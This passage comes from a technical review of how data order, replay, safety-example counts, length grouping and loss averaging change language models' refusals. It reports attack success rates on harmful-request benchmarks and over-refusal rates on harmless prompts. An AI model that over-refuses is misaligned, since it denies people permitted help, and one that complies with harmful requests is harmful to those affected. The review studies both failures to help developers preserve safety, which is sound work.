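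Labelling errors could also inflate the correlation. Two shuffles of one base model often write nearly the same answer, and the same mistake on both would make them look more alike than they are. To check this, the researchers themselves labelled 1,200 answers from four models. With only three answers per prompt and no noise correction, their labels gave a correlation of 0.635 between two shuffles and 0.479 between two pretraining runs. WildGuard's labels for the same answers gave 0.773 and 0.570. The human labels confirm that a shuffle changes less than a new pretraining run does, but there are too few of them to confirm the exact figure of 0.984.

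The largest models in the study had one billion parameters, far fewer than the assistants most people use. Smaller models gave similar results, with correlations between shuffles of 0.988 at 150 million parameters and 0.981 at 300 million. All the models had the same type of post-training, without reinforcement learning. Repeating the whole study with larger models would take a lot of compute because it requires several pretraining runs per recipe. Testing only the shuffle would take much less because it needs only one large base model.

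### A wider spread after harmless fine-tuning

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports a gap much larger than three points. Five versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model fulfilled between 0.73 and 0.82 of 440 harmful requests. The researchers had trained the model on about 14,600 everyday questions and answers from the Dolly dataset, none of them safety-related. The gap was this large after four epochs.

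Data order may explain only part of the variation in refusals. The paper mentions "different random seeds" but doesn't list what the seeds controlled. The researchers used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, so the seed may also have set the starting values of some of the added weights.

Sampling also contributed to the spread in scores. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely next word, so any spread comes from training. At 0.7, which the researchers consider more realistic, the spread reflects randomness in both training and word choice, and they report this gap as the most extreme result. Repeated tests of a single model also gave different scores, which generally varied more after fine-tuning than before.

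As a rough calculation, if a model had a 78% chance of fulfilling each of the 440 requests, sampling alone would typically make its fulfilment rate span about 0.05 across five tests with one answer per request. That is more than half of the observed gap. Sampling probably contributed less than this, because a model fulfils some requests almost always and others almost never. Chang and colleagues had far more answers per model, which reduced the sampling error in the overall rate to about 0.15 points.

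The training data may also have made the Llama model less stable, because it contained no refusals to reinforce what the model had learned earlier. In the study by Chang and colleagues, about one in eight SFT examples was safety data. But the two studies differ in many other ways, so this is only a guess.

The content of the data mattered. Fine-tuning on Dolly substantially raised the harmfulness score with every seed. The scores were much lower when the researchers kept the questions but replaced the answers with ones the model had written itself.

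### Biases, and a task on the borderline

Seeds also affect behavior unrelated to refusal. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested models for 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgment. One is anchoring, where an irrelevant number influences an estimate. To test for it, they asked a model how much of a budget it would allocate, sometimes after first asking whether it would allocate more than 74%. The difference between the answers with and without the first question gives a score from −1 to 1, where zero means no systematic bias.

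One study fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B with three seeds each. Bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on a standard knowledge test did. Some biases were stable, while others were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another. Each seed set both the initial LoRA weights and the batch order, so the results don't isolate the effect of order.

Pretraining again had a stronger influence. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the other's instruction data as well as its own, and the resulting bias patterns grouped more closely by base model than by dataset. But OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in training text, so this comparison is less precise than one between pretraining seeds. Cognitive biases are only loosely related to values, and the study did not measure political opinions or sycophancy.

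Yang and Park (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They pretrained 278 very small models on geometric facts about cities, such as the distance between two of them, changing only the pretraining seed. They then fine-tuned the models to calculate angles between lines connecting cities. Each training example used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world, and they tested the models on examples that combined the two.

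To separate the effects of pretraining and data order, Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the models with 14 data orders each. The pretraining seed explained 89.9% of the variance in test accuracy, but this overstates its importance because they had picked the seven models to range from very good to very poor. With 43 randomly chosen models and ten orders each, the pretraining seed explained 73.6%. The remaining quarter or so came from data order and any other randomness in fine-tuning.

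Order mattered most for borderline models. The best of the seven scored between 0.336 and 0.446 depending on the order, and the two worst never reached 0.10. One borderline model ranged from 0.093 to 0.308, so it scored near the level of guessing after some orders and partly learned the task after others. The task is artificial and tests an ability instead of a refusal, but the result shows that an average across models can obscure a large effect of order on a few of them.

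### What a shuffle can and cannot change

Changing the safety examples has a far larger effect than reordering them. Chang and colleagues replaced all 110,800 safety examples in SFT with the same number from other public datasets and left the rest of the training unchanged. The correlation between versions of the same base models trained on the old and new safety data was 0.558, compared with 0.984 for a reshuffle. The share of jailbreak prompts answered fell from 49% to 25%, according to WildGuard's labels.

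Most of the drop in correlation came from one of the two collections of test prompts. The old safety data included training prompts from that collection, which may have made its effect on the test unusually specific. On the other collection, the correlation was 0.821.

In these small models, a random reshuffle could raise or lower a model's refusal rate by a few points, and by more on some over-refusal tests. It could also change whether a model refused borderline prompts, which matters to anyone judging a training method from a single run. It did not give a model a different set of weaknesses, and it had much less influence than the choice of safety data.

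These limits apply only to random orders. A random shuffle spreads the safety examples fairly evenly through SFT, so every version of a model is still being trained on refusals near the end. An order that puts all the safety examples at the beginning or the end could have a larger effect than the small one seen from reshuffling.

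## Does it matter whether safety training comes first, last or throughout?

Models lose safety training most easily when it comes first and other training follows. Putting it last avoids that loss but sometimes weakens what the model learned earlier. Mixing safety examples into every later stage also prevents most of the loss, but it can make a model refuse harmless requests far more often. These effects can reach tens of percentage points, whereas Chang and colleagues found differences of only a few points between random shuffles.

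### Two datasets in both orders

Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of block order in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*. They trained Llama 2 7B on a safety dataset and a capability dataset, one after the other, for 100 updates each. They tested every pairing of three safety datasets with three capability datasets, in both orders and with three seeds. The researchers cut each dataset to about 2,240 examples, although their summary lists 6,300 for one of them. They started from the base model because a model already tuned as an assistant might have refused some of the test questions.

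One safety dataset, ToxiGenQA, contains questions about whether a statement about a demographic group is toxic. Another, the Bias Benchmark for QA, has multiple-choice questions that invite a stereotype, such as whether rich or poor people in a divided neighborhood use drugs. If the text gives no evidence either way, the right choice is "can't answer". A third, SaFeRDialogues, is used to train a model to respond gracefully when a user objects to something offensive in its last reply. The capability datasets cover grade-school science, commonsense questions with five choices, and commonsense statements that the model must accept or reject.

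The table gives the points of accuracy that the model lost on its first dataset while training on its second.

| Pair of datasets | Loss on safety, when safety came first | Loss on capability, when capability came first |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and science | 43.45 | 1.02 |
| Bias and five-choice commonsense | 46.85 | 16.87 |
| Bias and yes-or-no commonsense | 13.52 | 7.37 |
| Toxicity and science | 6.87 | 0.10 |
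| Toxicity and five-choice commonsense | 3.98 | −0.05 |
| Toxicity and yes-or-no commonsense | 38.05 | 9.29 |
| Dialogues and science | 3.21 | 0.38 |
| Dialogues and five-choice commonsense | 0.84 | −0.03 |
| Dialogues and yes-or-no commonsense | 4.36 | −1.00 |

In all nine pairs, the model's score fell more on the safety dataset than on the capability dataset. For bias and science, training on the bias questions last rather than first was clearly better, because the final score was 43 points higher on bias and only 1.4 points lower on science.

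Other pairs are less clear-cut. Five of the nine safety losses were below seven points, and five-choice commonsense fell by 17 points after training on bias questions. The small losses on yes-or-no commonsense are also misleading, because the model scored only about 61% on that dataset to begin with and guessing gives about 50%. Training on toxicity afterwards removed most of that gain over guessing. In the opposite order, toxicity accuracy fell from 91% to 53%, also close to guessing. The two datasets may interfere this much because both train the model to pick one of two answers. Ung and colleagues note this shared format and suggest that such similarities affect forgetting.

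The collapse on bias questions may also have a simple cause. Science questions always have a definite answer, so training on them could teach the model to stop choosing "can't answer". If half the test questions are ambiguous, as in the training set, a model that got every clear question right and every ambiguous one wrong would score 50%. The models scored close to that, with 55% after training on science questions and 51% after five-choice commonsense questions. Ung and colleagues report much lower accuracy on ambiguous questions than on clear ones, which fits this explanation.

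The forgetting was uneven across demographic groups. Accuracy fell most for statements about Muslims, whichever capability dataset followed the toxicity training. In the worst case, accuracy for one group fell ten points more than the average. But none of the nine pairs tests whether a model refuses a harmful request. Two of the three safety datasets test only whether a model can classify toxicity or avoid a biased answer.

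### Are some lessons easier to lose than others?

Ung and colleagues traced the difference to the shape of the loss. When training on dataset A ends near a minimum, A's loss has almost no slope there, so a small movement away raises it only through curvature:

$$L_A(\theta_{AB}) - L_A(\theta_A) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} H \,\Delta\theta \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho(H)\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2 .$$

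Here Δθ is the change in the weights during training on B, H is the Hessian of A's loss, and ρ(H) is the curvature in the direction where that loss bends most sharply. The possible damage doubles if this curvature doubles, and quadruples if the weights move twice as far. A model in a narrow minimum can therefore forget more than a model in a wide one, even if both move equally far.

The researchers estimated ρ(H) from 50 training examples per dataset. The minima for bias and toxicity were markedly sharper than those for the capability datasets, while the dialogues, the safety dataset that the model forgot least, had a flatter minimum. Curvature accounted for 85% of the variance in average forgetting, but there were only six datasets, and one or two very sharp minima can determine the fitted line. Separately, a higher learning rate in the second stage caused more forgetting, which fits the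 other half of the bound, the distance. Changing the learning rate of the first stage had no consistent effect.

The bound is only an upper limit, since the weights can move far in a direction where the loss is flat without doing harm. It also describes the loss, which may rise smoothly while behavior changes suddenly. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies refusal using an idea from earlier research, the safety basin, which is the region around an assistant's weights within which it still refuses harmful requests. Small movements inside the basin barely change the attack success rate, but the rate rises steeply at the edge.

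Bach and colleagues fine-tuned two assistants on 3,000 everyday instructions, selected by the size of the gradient each one produced at the start. Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rate rose from 2.1% to 18.4% with the largest-gradient instructions, to 12.7% with a random selection, and to only 5.8% with medium-gradient instructions. The ranking was the same for Llama-3.1-8B. According to the researchers, large gradients come mainly from tasks with very short target answers, where an assistant would normally write a longer reply. Harmless data can therefore damage refusals more or less depending on how much it conflicts with the assistant's usual way of answering.

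### Three harmless tasks in six orders

*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* tests refusal directly. The researchers started from the assistant versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, so whatever safety training these had came first in every run. They then trained each model on three harmless tasks (writing code, summarizing German texts and answering science questions) in all six possible orders. The model went through each task's 5,000 examples three times, with a new learning-rate schedule for every task.

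The attack success rate is the share of 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, that a model answered harmfully, as judged by a separate model. Before the extra training, the rate was 52.1% for Mistral and 5.8% for Llama. The table shows the rates after all three tasks. The columns marked "with replay" show the rates when the researchers added safety examples to every task.

| Order of tasks | Mistral | Mistral with replay | Llama | Llama with replay |
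|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, science | 76.2% | 6.2% | 43.3% | 0.8% |
| Summaries, code, science | 74.6% | 6.7% | 52.1% | 1.2% |
| Code, science, summaries | 73.8% | 6.2% | 33.8% | 0.8% |
| Science, code, summaries | 62.5% | 8.8% | 27.9% | 0.8% |
| Summaries, science, code | 67.1% | 8.3% | 24.6% | 0.8% |
| Science, summaries, code | 57.9% | 8.3% | 19.6% | 2.1% |

Without replay, every order left both models less safe than before. Depending on the order, safety fell by 6 to 24 points for Mistral and by 14 to 46 points for Llama, although all six versions of each model trained on the same examples.

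Random variation is unlikely to explain a range this wide. The researchers repeated the first order in the table with three seeds and found standard deviations of 1.3 points for Mistral and 2.5 for Llama. Across the six orders, the standard deviations were 7.4 and 12.2 points, about five times as large. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of the variation between seeds, and the other orders could vary more. A second seed for Mistral reproduced the ranking by final task, with average rates of 74.8% when science came last, 70.6% for summaries and 66.9% for code. The gap between science and code was eight points with that seed and 13 with the original.

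By a rough calculation, the last task accounts for 91% of the variance in the six final scores for Llama and 61% for Mistral. These shares somewhat overstate the evidence, because grouping six unrelated numbers into three pairs would give a share of 40% on average.

However, the damage done by the same task varied widely with its position. Training on science questions raised Llama's attack success rate by 4.6 percentage points, to 10.4%, when they came first. They added 4 or 10 points when they came second, depending on the task before them, and 13 or 22 when they came last. The two orders that ended with science had an average final rate of 47.7%. A developer who trained a fresh copy of Llama on the science data alone would have thought the data fairly safe.

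The safety basin may explain this. Science questions have short answers, and Bach and colleagues found that kind of data most damaging, but a fresh model may start far enough from the basin's edge to stay inside it. After two other tasks have moved the weights closer to the edge, the same data could push the model out. Nobody has measured the basin at each step of these runs, and the explanation doesn't account for code, which raised Llama to 30.4% when it came first.

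Surprisingly, training on code after the other two tasks lowered the attack success rate in all four cases, by as much as 15 points for Mistral and 14 for Llama, though never back to its starting level. This may be because a model just trained on code gives less useful answers to harmful requests, so the judge counts fewer of them as harmful, but the study doesn't test this.

The extra training made both models more willing to comply in general. Before it, Llama refused 72.4% of the requests in OR-Bench-Hard, a test of harmless requests that look dangerous. Afterwards it refused an average of 12.3% across the six orders, and Mistral's rate fell from 13.0% to 4.0%. Judged only by over-refusal, both models would seem to have improved.

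Training in stages on a single task can cause the same kind of damage. When the researchers trained the models on only 5,000 code examples, split into three stages, attack success rose by 17.5 points for Mistral and 22.9 for Llama. The size of the order effect depends on the test and the model. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, Llama's standard deviation across orders was 4.6 points instead of 12.2. Gemma-2-9B started at 2.1% on HarmBench and ended between 5.8% and 15.4%, depending on the order.

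### Safety examples in every stage

Replay mixes examples of earlier training into later training to limit forgetting. The researchers added the same 500 safety examples to each of the three tasks, so they made up about 9% of the data in every pass. These were 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers. The harmless requests sounded suspicious, to teach the model when not to refuse.

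A model can learn from such examples in two ways, which the study separates with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \beta\, L_{\text{replay}} + \alpha\, \mathrm{MSE}\bigl(z_\theta, z_0\bigr).$$

The first term is ordinary SFT on the task. The second, supervised replay, is SFT on the refusals and helpful answers in the safety set. The third, distillation, penalizes the average squared difference between the model's logits z_θ (the raw scores it gives to every possible next token) and the original assistant's logits z_0. The researchers switched each of the last two terms on or off by setting α and β to 1 or 0.

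The next table gives averages over three of the six orders. Lower numbers are better in every column.

| Addition to each task | Mistral: attack success | Mistral: over-refusal | Llama: attack success | Llama: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Nothing | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Supervised replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
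| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Distillation keeps the model close to the original assistant, including its faults. Mistral still answered nearly half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused three quarters of the difficult harmless ones. Supervised replay changes the model more. It almost eliminated Mistral's harmful answers, even though the safety set contained only harmful requests that the original assistant had already refused. Training on those refusals evidently made Mistral also refuse harmful requests it used to answer, and many harmless ones too.

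Llama's over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard was so high from the start that it had little room to rise. On XSTest, an easier test, supervised replay raised its over-refusal from 4.8% to 24.9%. Distillation alone left it at 4.5%, and combining the two methods gave 10.5%. Adding distillation to supervised replay therefore removed much of Llama's excess caution with almost no loss of safety, but it removed less of Mistral's and raised Mistral's attack success by six points.

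With both terms, attack success across all six orders stayed between 6.2% and 8.8% for Mistral and between 0.8% and 2.1% for Llama. Llama's range amounts to between two and five harmful answers out of 240. Rates near zero can't vary much, which explains part of this stability. The results with distillation alone are better evidence that replay reduces the influence of order. Mistral's attack success still averaged 46.7%, but its standard deviation over three orders fell from 10.1 points to 3.8.

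Over-refusal still varied with both terms in place. For Mistral, it ranged from 56.0% to 67.8% across the six task orders, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points. The standard deviation across three seeds of a single order was 3.8 points, so task order may have contributed little to this variation.

These runs don't show that safety examples work better spread throughout training than placed at the end. The runs with replay used 500 safety examples that the runs without it never used, so the comparison combines the effect of extra safety data with the effect of its position. The replay runs also had more updates and no length grouping, but a control for those differences shifted the averages by at most 3.3 points. The study didn't include a direct test, which would train on the same 500 examples once in a block at the end and once spread through all the tasks.

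For two of the orders, the researchers also tried a set of safety examples that was half harmful and half harmless requests, again with both terms. This lowered Mistral's over-refusal by 11 and 15 points, but raised attack success by 5.5 points in one order and 1.2 in the other. None of the replay methods noticeably hurt performance on the three tasks. Mistral's code scores, for example, were between 53.2 and 54.1 with every method, so a developer who checked only task performance would miss the large differences in refusal.

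Measuring a model's internal activity isn't a reliable substitute for testing its answers, either. The researchers tracked the refusal direction, the average difference between a model's internal activity on harmful and on harmless prompts. In Mistral, distillation kept this direction almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of 0.976 to the original, where 1 means identical. Supervised replay changed it much more, lowering the similarity to 0.718, but produced far fewer harmful answers. Removing the direction from Llama's activity eliminated 71% of its refusals after distillation but only 6% after supervised replay, because refusal had come to depend on something that this measurement doesn't capture.

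The study also tested SafeLoRA, a repair that needs no safety examples. After training, SafeLoRA adjusts the weight changes to bring them closer to the difference between the assistant's weights and its base model's. It reduced Llama's attack success rate from 38.3% to 20.3% but raised over-refusal from 11.1% to 43.7%. At the same setting, Mistral became slightly less safe.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness in both orders

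The experiments so far used SFT. In *OrthAlign*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared two orders of preference optimization. They trained a Llama 3 model with DPO on 10,000 pairs of answers that favor harmlessness and 10,000 that favor helpfulness. Both stages teach the model how to behave as an assistant, and they partly conflict. The harmless rate is the share of AdvBench requests that the model answered safely. The helpful score is a win rate from a judge model, with the starting model at 50%.

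| DPO training | Harmless rate | Helpful win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Harmlessness only | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| Helpfulness only | 38.5% | 77.2% |
| Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 66.5% | 72.3% |
| Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 75.1% | 62.4% |

Each objective scored higher when it was trained last than when it was trained first, by 8.5 points for harmlessness and 9.9 for helpfulness. But much of the first stage's effect survived the second. A model trained on harmlessness and then helpfulness still scored 28 points higher on harmlessness than one trained on helpfulness alone. A model trained in the other order scored about 26 points higher on helpfulness than one trained on harmlessness alone.

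The scores for training on harmlessness first need some caution, because the paper's comparison of orders repeats the opposite order's two scores in that row, next to an average that doesn't match them. The table above uses the scores from the paper's main results for the same pair of objectives, where the average does match. Lin and colleagues also don't report how much the scores in this comparison vary across seeds, so it's unclear how much of a nine-point gap is noise.

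Lin and colleagues' own method, OrthAlign, shows the same tendency. It restricts the second stage to directions in the weights that the first stage hardly used, to keep the two from interfering. Training harmlessness first gave a harmless rate of 88.1% and a helpful win rate of 71.1%, while training it last gave 92.7% and 61.9%. The method protected harmlessness well in both orders, but each objective still scored higher when it was trained last. Lin and colleagues describe OrthAlign as robust to order because the two averages are similar, at 79.6% and 77.3%. But changing the order moved harmlessness by about five points and helpfulness by about nine in the opposite direction, which would matter to anyone who cares more about one objective than the other.

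### How many safety examples are enough?

Ung and colleagues added a third stage, which trained the model on its safety dataset again after the capability training. A random 5% of the safety data, or roughly 110 examples, restored accuracy almost to its original level, with a small loss on the capability task. The third stage still had 100 updates, so the model saw each example many times. The model evidently relearned the lost behavior quickly, at least after harmless training, but recovery from deliberately harmful data is a different problem.

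*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (Pham, Thalanki and colleagues, 2025) varied the number and type of examples more systematically, mixing between 50 and 1,000 safety examples into 20,000 ordinary instructions and training Llama 2 7B on the result. With no safety examples, the model gave unsafe answers to about 58% of the attack prompts in the SALAD-Bench test.

| Safety examples added | Share of ordinary data | Attack success, random examples | Attack success, refusals from all harm categories |
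|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.25% | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 0.75% | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 1.25% | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 2.5% | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Most of the benefit came from the first 250 examples, while over-refusal kept growing as the researchers added more. (The paper's abstract mentions a 41% reduction in harmfulness from 0.05% additional data, but in its results that reduction belongs to 100 examples, which is 0.5%.)

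Pham and colleagues sorted the safety data into four types: refusals of harmful requests, safe but cooperative answers to harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests, and ordinary helpful answers. Using 50 examples of a single type, they found that refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most. They then drew these refusals evenly from every category of harm (last column of the table). This selection beat a random one by seven points with 100 or 150 examples but by only about one point with 500, so careful selection matters mainly when safety data is scarce.

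It's uncertain how much of this comes from preserving earlier safety training. The main model appears to be the base version of Llama 2, which had no safety training to forget, so the examples may have taught it to refuse for the first time. Careful selection also beat random selection with Llama-3-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Instruct, two assistants that had already had safety training. With 50 examples, its advantage on a harmfulness score was larger for these two than for Llama 2, but with 100 it was smaller.

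Developers who adapt someone else's assistant usually have no access to its original safety data, so in *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) had the assistant write a replacement. It generates safety-related requests and answers them, and a guard model then picks out the unsafe answers for revision. When this material made up 10% of the training data for five harmless tasks, an average of 0.6% of Llama 3's answers were harmful, compared with 6.3% without safety data. For Mistral, the figures were 13.7% and 45.5%. For OLMo 2, whose original safety data is public, the self-written examples worked about as well as the originals.

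The most valuable examples were requests that the assistant had initially answered unsafely. When Fang and colleagues removed these examples, Llama 3 still gave harmful answers 5.0% of the time, compared with 0.6% when they kept the examples and revised the answers. Examples that the model already handled well added little, probably because their loss is low and their gradients are small.

Adding more safety data sometimes made the model less safe. After training on mathematics problems with a 10% share of safety data, Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 0.9% of one set of jailbreaks. This rose to 8.1% with a 30% share. Fang and colleagues suggest that too much added data introduces noise. Another possibility is that they ran short of difficult examples. They aimed for equal numbers of difficult and easy ones, but unsafe answers made up less than 10% of the material, so a larger safety set may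 have contained a smaller proportion of difficult examples.

The wrong safety data can make a model much less safe. Adding examples from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, raised Llama 3's rate of harmful answers from 6.3% to 31.6% and OLMo 2's from 1.0% to 14.0%. Fang and colleagues blame low-quality examples. Pham and colleagues' results support this, because BeaverTails worked better for them after they kept its harmful requests and had a model replace the answers with refusals. Fang and colleagues measured only harmful answers and task accuracy, so some of their method's success could come from excessive refusal, as it did with supervised replay in Mistral.

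A developer can also protect refusals by choosing the task data more carefully. Bach and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on four tasks in sequence without any safety examples. The attack success rate, averaged over the stages, was 36.7% with ordinary training and 31.1% when they trained on a random selection of the data. When they kept only the fifth of each batch with gradients closest to the median, the rate was 10.2%, and task performance was slightly better than with ordinary training. Limiting the size of all gradients instead gave 31.2%, so the benefit came from leaving out particular examples, not just from taking smaller steps. The selection requires about 50% more computation, and Llama-3.1-8B's average attack success rate was still 18.3% with it, down from 44.2%.

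## Does grouping examples for speed change what a model learns?

Grouping examples for speed can change what a model learns, mainly because it changes how much each example counts. Refusals are often short, so software that groups examples by length tends to put them in the same batches. Under a common way of averaging the loss, each refusal then has far more influence than it would in a mixed batch. Whether this makes the model refuse more often is unknown. The only comparison of length grouping that seems to have measured safety found small differences, and its training data contained no refusals.

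### Padding and length grouping

The software pads short examples because a GPU processes a batch as a rectangular table with one row per example. The padding doesn't count towards the loss but still takes up computing time. Suppose a batch contains eight refusals of 30 tokens and eight essays of 600 tokens. The table has 16 × 600 = 9,600 cells, but only 5,040 contain text, so nearly half of the computation goes into padding.

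Length grouping avoids most of this. Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.trainer_pt_utils*, from an older version of its training library, shows how one widely used sampler does it. The sampler first shuffles the whole dataset and cuts it into "mega-batches", each holding up to 50 ordinary batches. It then sorts the examples in each mega-batch from longest to shortest and splits them into batches in that order. Because the shuffle comes first, an example has different neighbours in each epoch. The sampler also moves the longest example in the dataset to the front, so that if a run is going to exhaust the GPU's memory, it does so immediately.

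This procedure changes the sequence as well as the grouping. With 16 examples per batch, a mega-batch holds 800. If half are short refusals and half are long essays, the model trains on about 25 batches of essays, then about 25 batches of refusals, then essays again. Each epoch ends with the shortest examples of the last mega-batch, so a run could finish on refusals. A decaying learning rate would leave them little effect, though. NVIDIA's sampler avoids this pattern by sorting the whole dataset, cutting it into batches and shuffling the batches.

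According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, random sampling is the default, and users can choose to group examples by length to reduce padding.

The Hugging Face sampler normally measures the length of the whole input, including the user's request, so it would group a one-line refusal of a long jailbreak prompt with other long examples. Length grouping puts refusals together mainly when both the refusals and the requests are short.

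### Packing and gradient accumulation

Packing reduces padding by placing several examples end to end in one row. A 2,048-token row would hold six or seven examples from the mixture of refusals and essays, usually some of each. Packed rows contain similar numbers of tokens, so packing tends to keep refusals mixed with longer answers, whereas length grouping separates them.

The software has to mark where each packed example ends. Otherwise the model may treat an essay and the refusal packed after it as one text, and learn to refuse partly in response to the essay. Hugging Face warns that if these boundaries are missing, some GPU programs for packed data treat the whole batch as a single sequence without raising an error.

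Gradient accumulation, by contrast, makes it possible to train with a batch that is too large to fit into memory. The software splits the batch into mini-batches, computes the gradient for each in turn, and adds it to a running total. It then updates the weights once and resets the total. In an example from Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation*, four mini-batches of eight examples produce the same update as a batch of 32.

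That equivalence depends on how the software averages the loss. Suppose two of the four mini-batches contain only refusals and the other two only essays. If the software averages the loss over all the tokens in the 32 examples at once, refusals get 4.8% of the weight. If it averages each mini-batch separately and then averages the four results, the same refusals get 50%.

According to Hugging Face, its trainer divides the loss by the total number of target tokens if the loss function supports this, otherwise by the number of mini-batches. The distinction received wide attention in October 2024, when *Bugs in LLM Training* (Daniel and Michael, 2024) described an error in gradient accumulation that affected language-model training generally. Daniel and Michael released a fix for Unsloth, their fine-tuning library. Training on several GPUs raises the same problem, because each GPU may hold a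 different number of tokens.

The correction makes tokens count equally within an update but not across updates, so length grouping can still change how much influence refusals have.

### How much does each refusal count?

Take a dataset that is half 30-token refusals and half 600-token essays, and suppose that the software averages the loss over all the answer tokens in a batch. In an evenly mixed batch of 16, the refusals' share of the loss is

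$$\frac{8 \times 30}{8 \times 30 + 8 \times 600} = \frac{240}{5040} \approx 4.8\%.$$

With length grouping, half of the batches contain only refusals and half only essays, so refusals supply the entire loss in half of all updates. A refusal token's weight rises 10.5-fold, from 1/5,040 to 1/480, while an essay token's weight falls from 1/5,040 to 1/9,600.

Two other ways of averaging remove the difference between mixed and grouped batches. The software can average each example's loss over its own tokens, then average over the examples. A refusal then counts as much as an essay, however the batches are made up. The software can also sum the loss over all tokens in a batch and divide by the same constant for every batch. Each token then has the same weight throughout training, so refusals, which make up 4.8% of the tokens, keep 4.8% of the weight.

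| How the software averages the loss | Refusals' share, mixed batches | Refusals' share, grouped batches |
|---|---|---|
| Over the tokens of each batch | 4.8% | 50% |
| Per example, then over examples | 50% | 50% |
| Over all tokens, with a fixed divisor | 4.8% | 4.8% |

Packing can have the opposite effect to length grouping. If the software averages the loss within each row separately, an unpacked refusal has a row to itself and counts as much as an essay. Once packed, it shares a row with essays, and its weight falls towards its share of the tokens. Switching packing on could therefore reduce the refusals' influence about tenfold without removing any of them.

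These calculated figures assume that every token has the same loss, but a model that already refuses confidently has a very low loss on refusals and learns little from them. They also assume perfectly even mixing. In randomly filled batches of 16, the refusals' average share would be about 5.4%, because batches with many refusals contain fewer tokens. With AdamW, which rescales its steps, ten times the weight in the loss also does not produce ten times the change in the model's parameters.

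A real dataset would usually contain a smaller share of refusals. If they made up 4% of the examples, about the share of safety data in the Olmo 3 dataset, length grouping would raise their weight roughly 19-fold, from 0.2% to 4%. The relative increase is larger when refusals are rare, although they would still carry only a small part of the total weight. The increase would be smaller if the refusals included long explanations, as many now do.

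### A speech model that separates grouping from order

Song, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Length-Based Training*, tested this kind of weighting directly, though in a speech model. They trained an 87-million-parameter model to predict the next token in recordings that a program called Mimi had converted into tokens. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better. The table shows averages over eight seeds, with the loss averaged over the tokens of each batch.

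| First epoch | Later epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Random batches | Random batches | 31.857 |
| Grouped by length, in random order | Random batches | 31.682 |
| Grouped by length, short to long | Random batches | 31.801 |
| Grouped by length, short to long | The same as in the first epoch | 32.082 |
| Grouped by length, in random order | Grouped again, in random order | 33.075 |

Grouping examples only in the first epoch lowered perplexity by 0.175. Ordering the same groups from short to long raised it back up by 0.120, so the small gain came from the contents of the batches, not from starting with short recordings.

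In a separate experiment, Song and colleagues kept the contents of every batch fixed and changed only the order of the batches. Going from short to long in the first epoch changed perplexity by 0.029 (p = 0.81), a difference that chance alone would often produce. When they sorted every epoch, perplexity rose by 0.654 with short-to-long order and by 2.911 with long-to-short order. The Hugging Face sampler also goes from long to short, but only within each mega-batch, so it is only loosely comparable.

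Song and colleagues then replaced the batch average with a loss that gives every token the same weight. Perplexity hardly changed for shuffled training, at 31.856, but rose to 31.880 for first-epoch grouping, which eliminated grouping's advantage. The original gain therefore seems to have come from giving extra weight to short recordings. Under the batch average, tokens from the shortest quarter of the recordings had 2.87 times the weight of those from the longest quarter when batches were grouped. Grouping had no significant effect with another speech tokenizer, EnCodec, whose sequences were nearly all the same length.

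The same mechanism is at work in the refusal example, where the corresponding ratio is 20. But the effect on perplexity was only about half a percent, and nobody has measured how a larger ratio affects a language model's behaviour. A small change in average loss is also weak evidence that behaviour stayed the same, because an overall score can hide large changes, as it did in Chen's experiment with two conventions.

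The last row of the table is closest to ordinary length grouping, because standard samplers group the data in every epoch. Its result was clearly worse than that of random batches. Reusing the same groups each time gave a similar result, 33.176, so rebuilding the groups did not cause the damage. Grouping in every epoch did much less harm when the batches ran from short to long. Song and colleagues don't explain why, but it may be because each epoch then ended on long recordings, which supply most of the tokens in a test. If so, ending on short recordings would also explain why the long-to-short order did so badly.

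The evidence from text is less precise. *THaLLE* (2024), a report from the research lab of the Thai company KBTG, describes fine-tuning 8-billion-parameter models for financial analysts' exams. The researchers concluded that length grouping reduced randomness and lowered performance, and they recommended leaving it off during early development. They gave no figures for the comparison, so readers can't tell how large the loss was or whether it exceeded the variation between seeds.

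### Length sorting in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the lengths of the model's answers aren't known in advance. If every update has to wait for the longest answer in a batch, much of the hardware stands idle. *SortedRL* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the waiting by training on short answers first.

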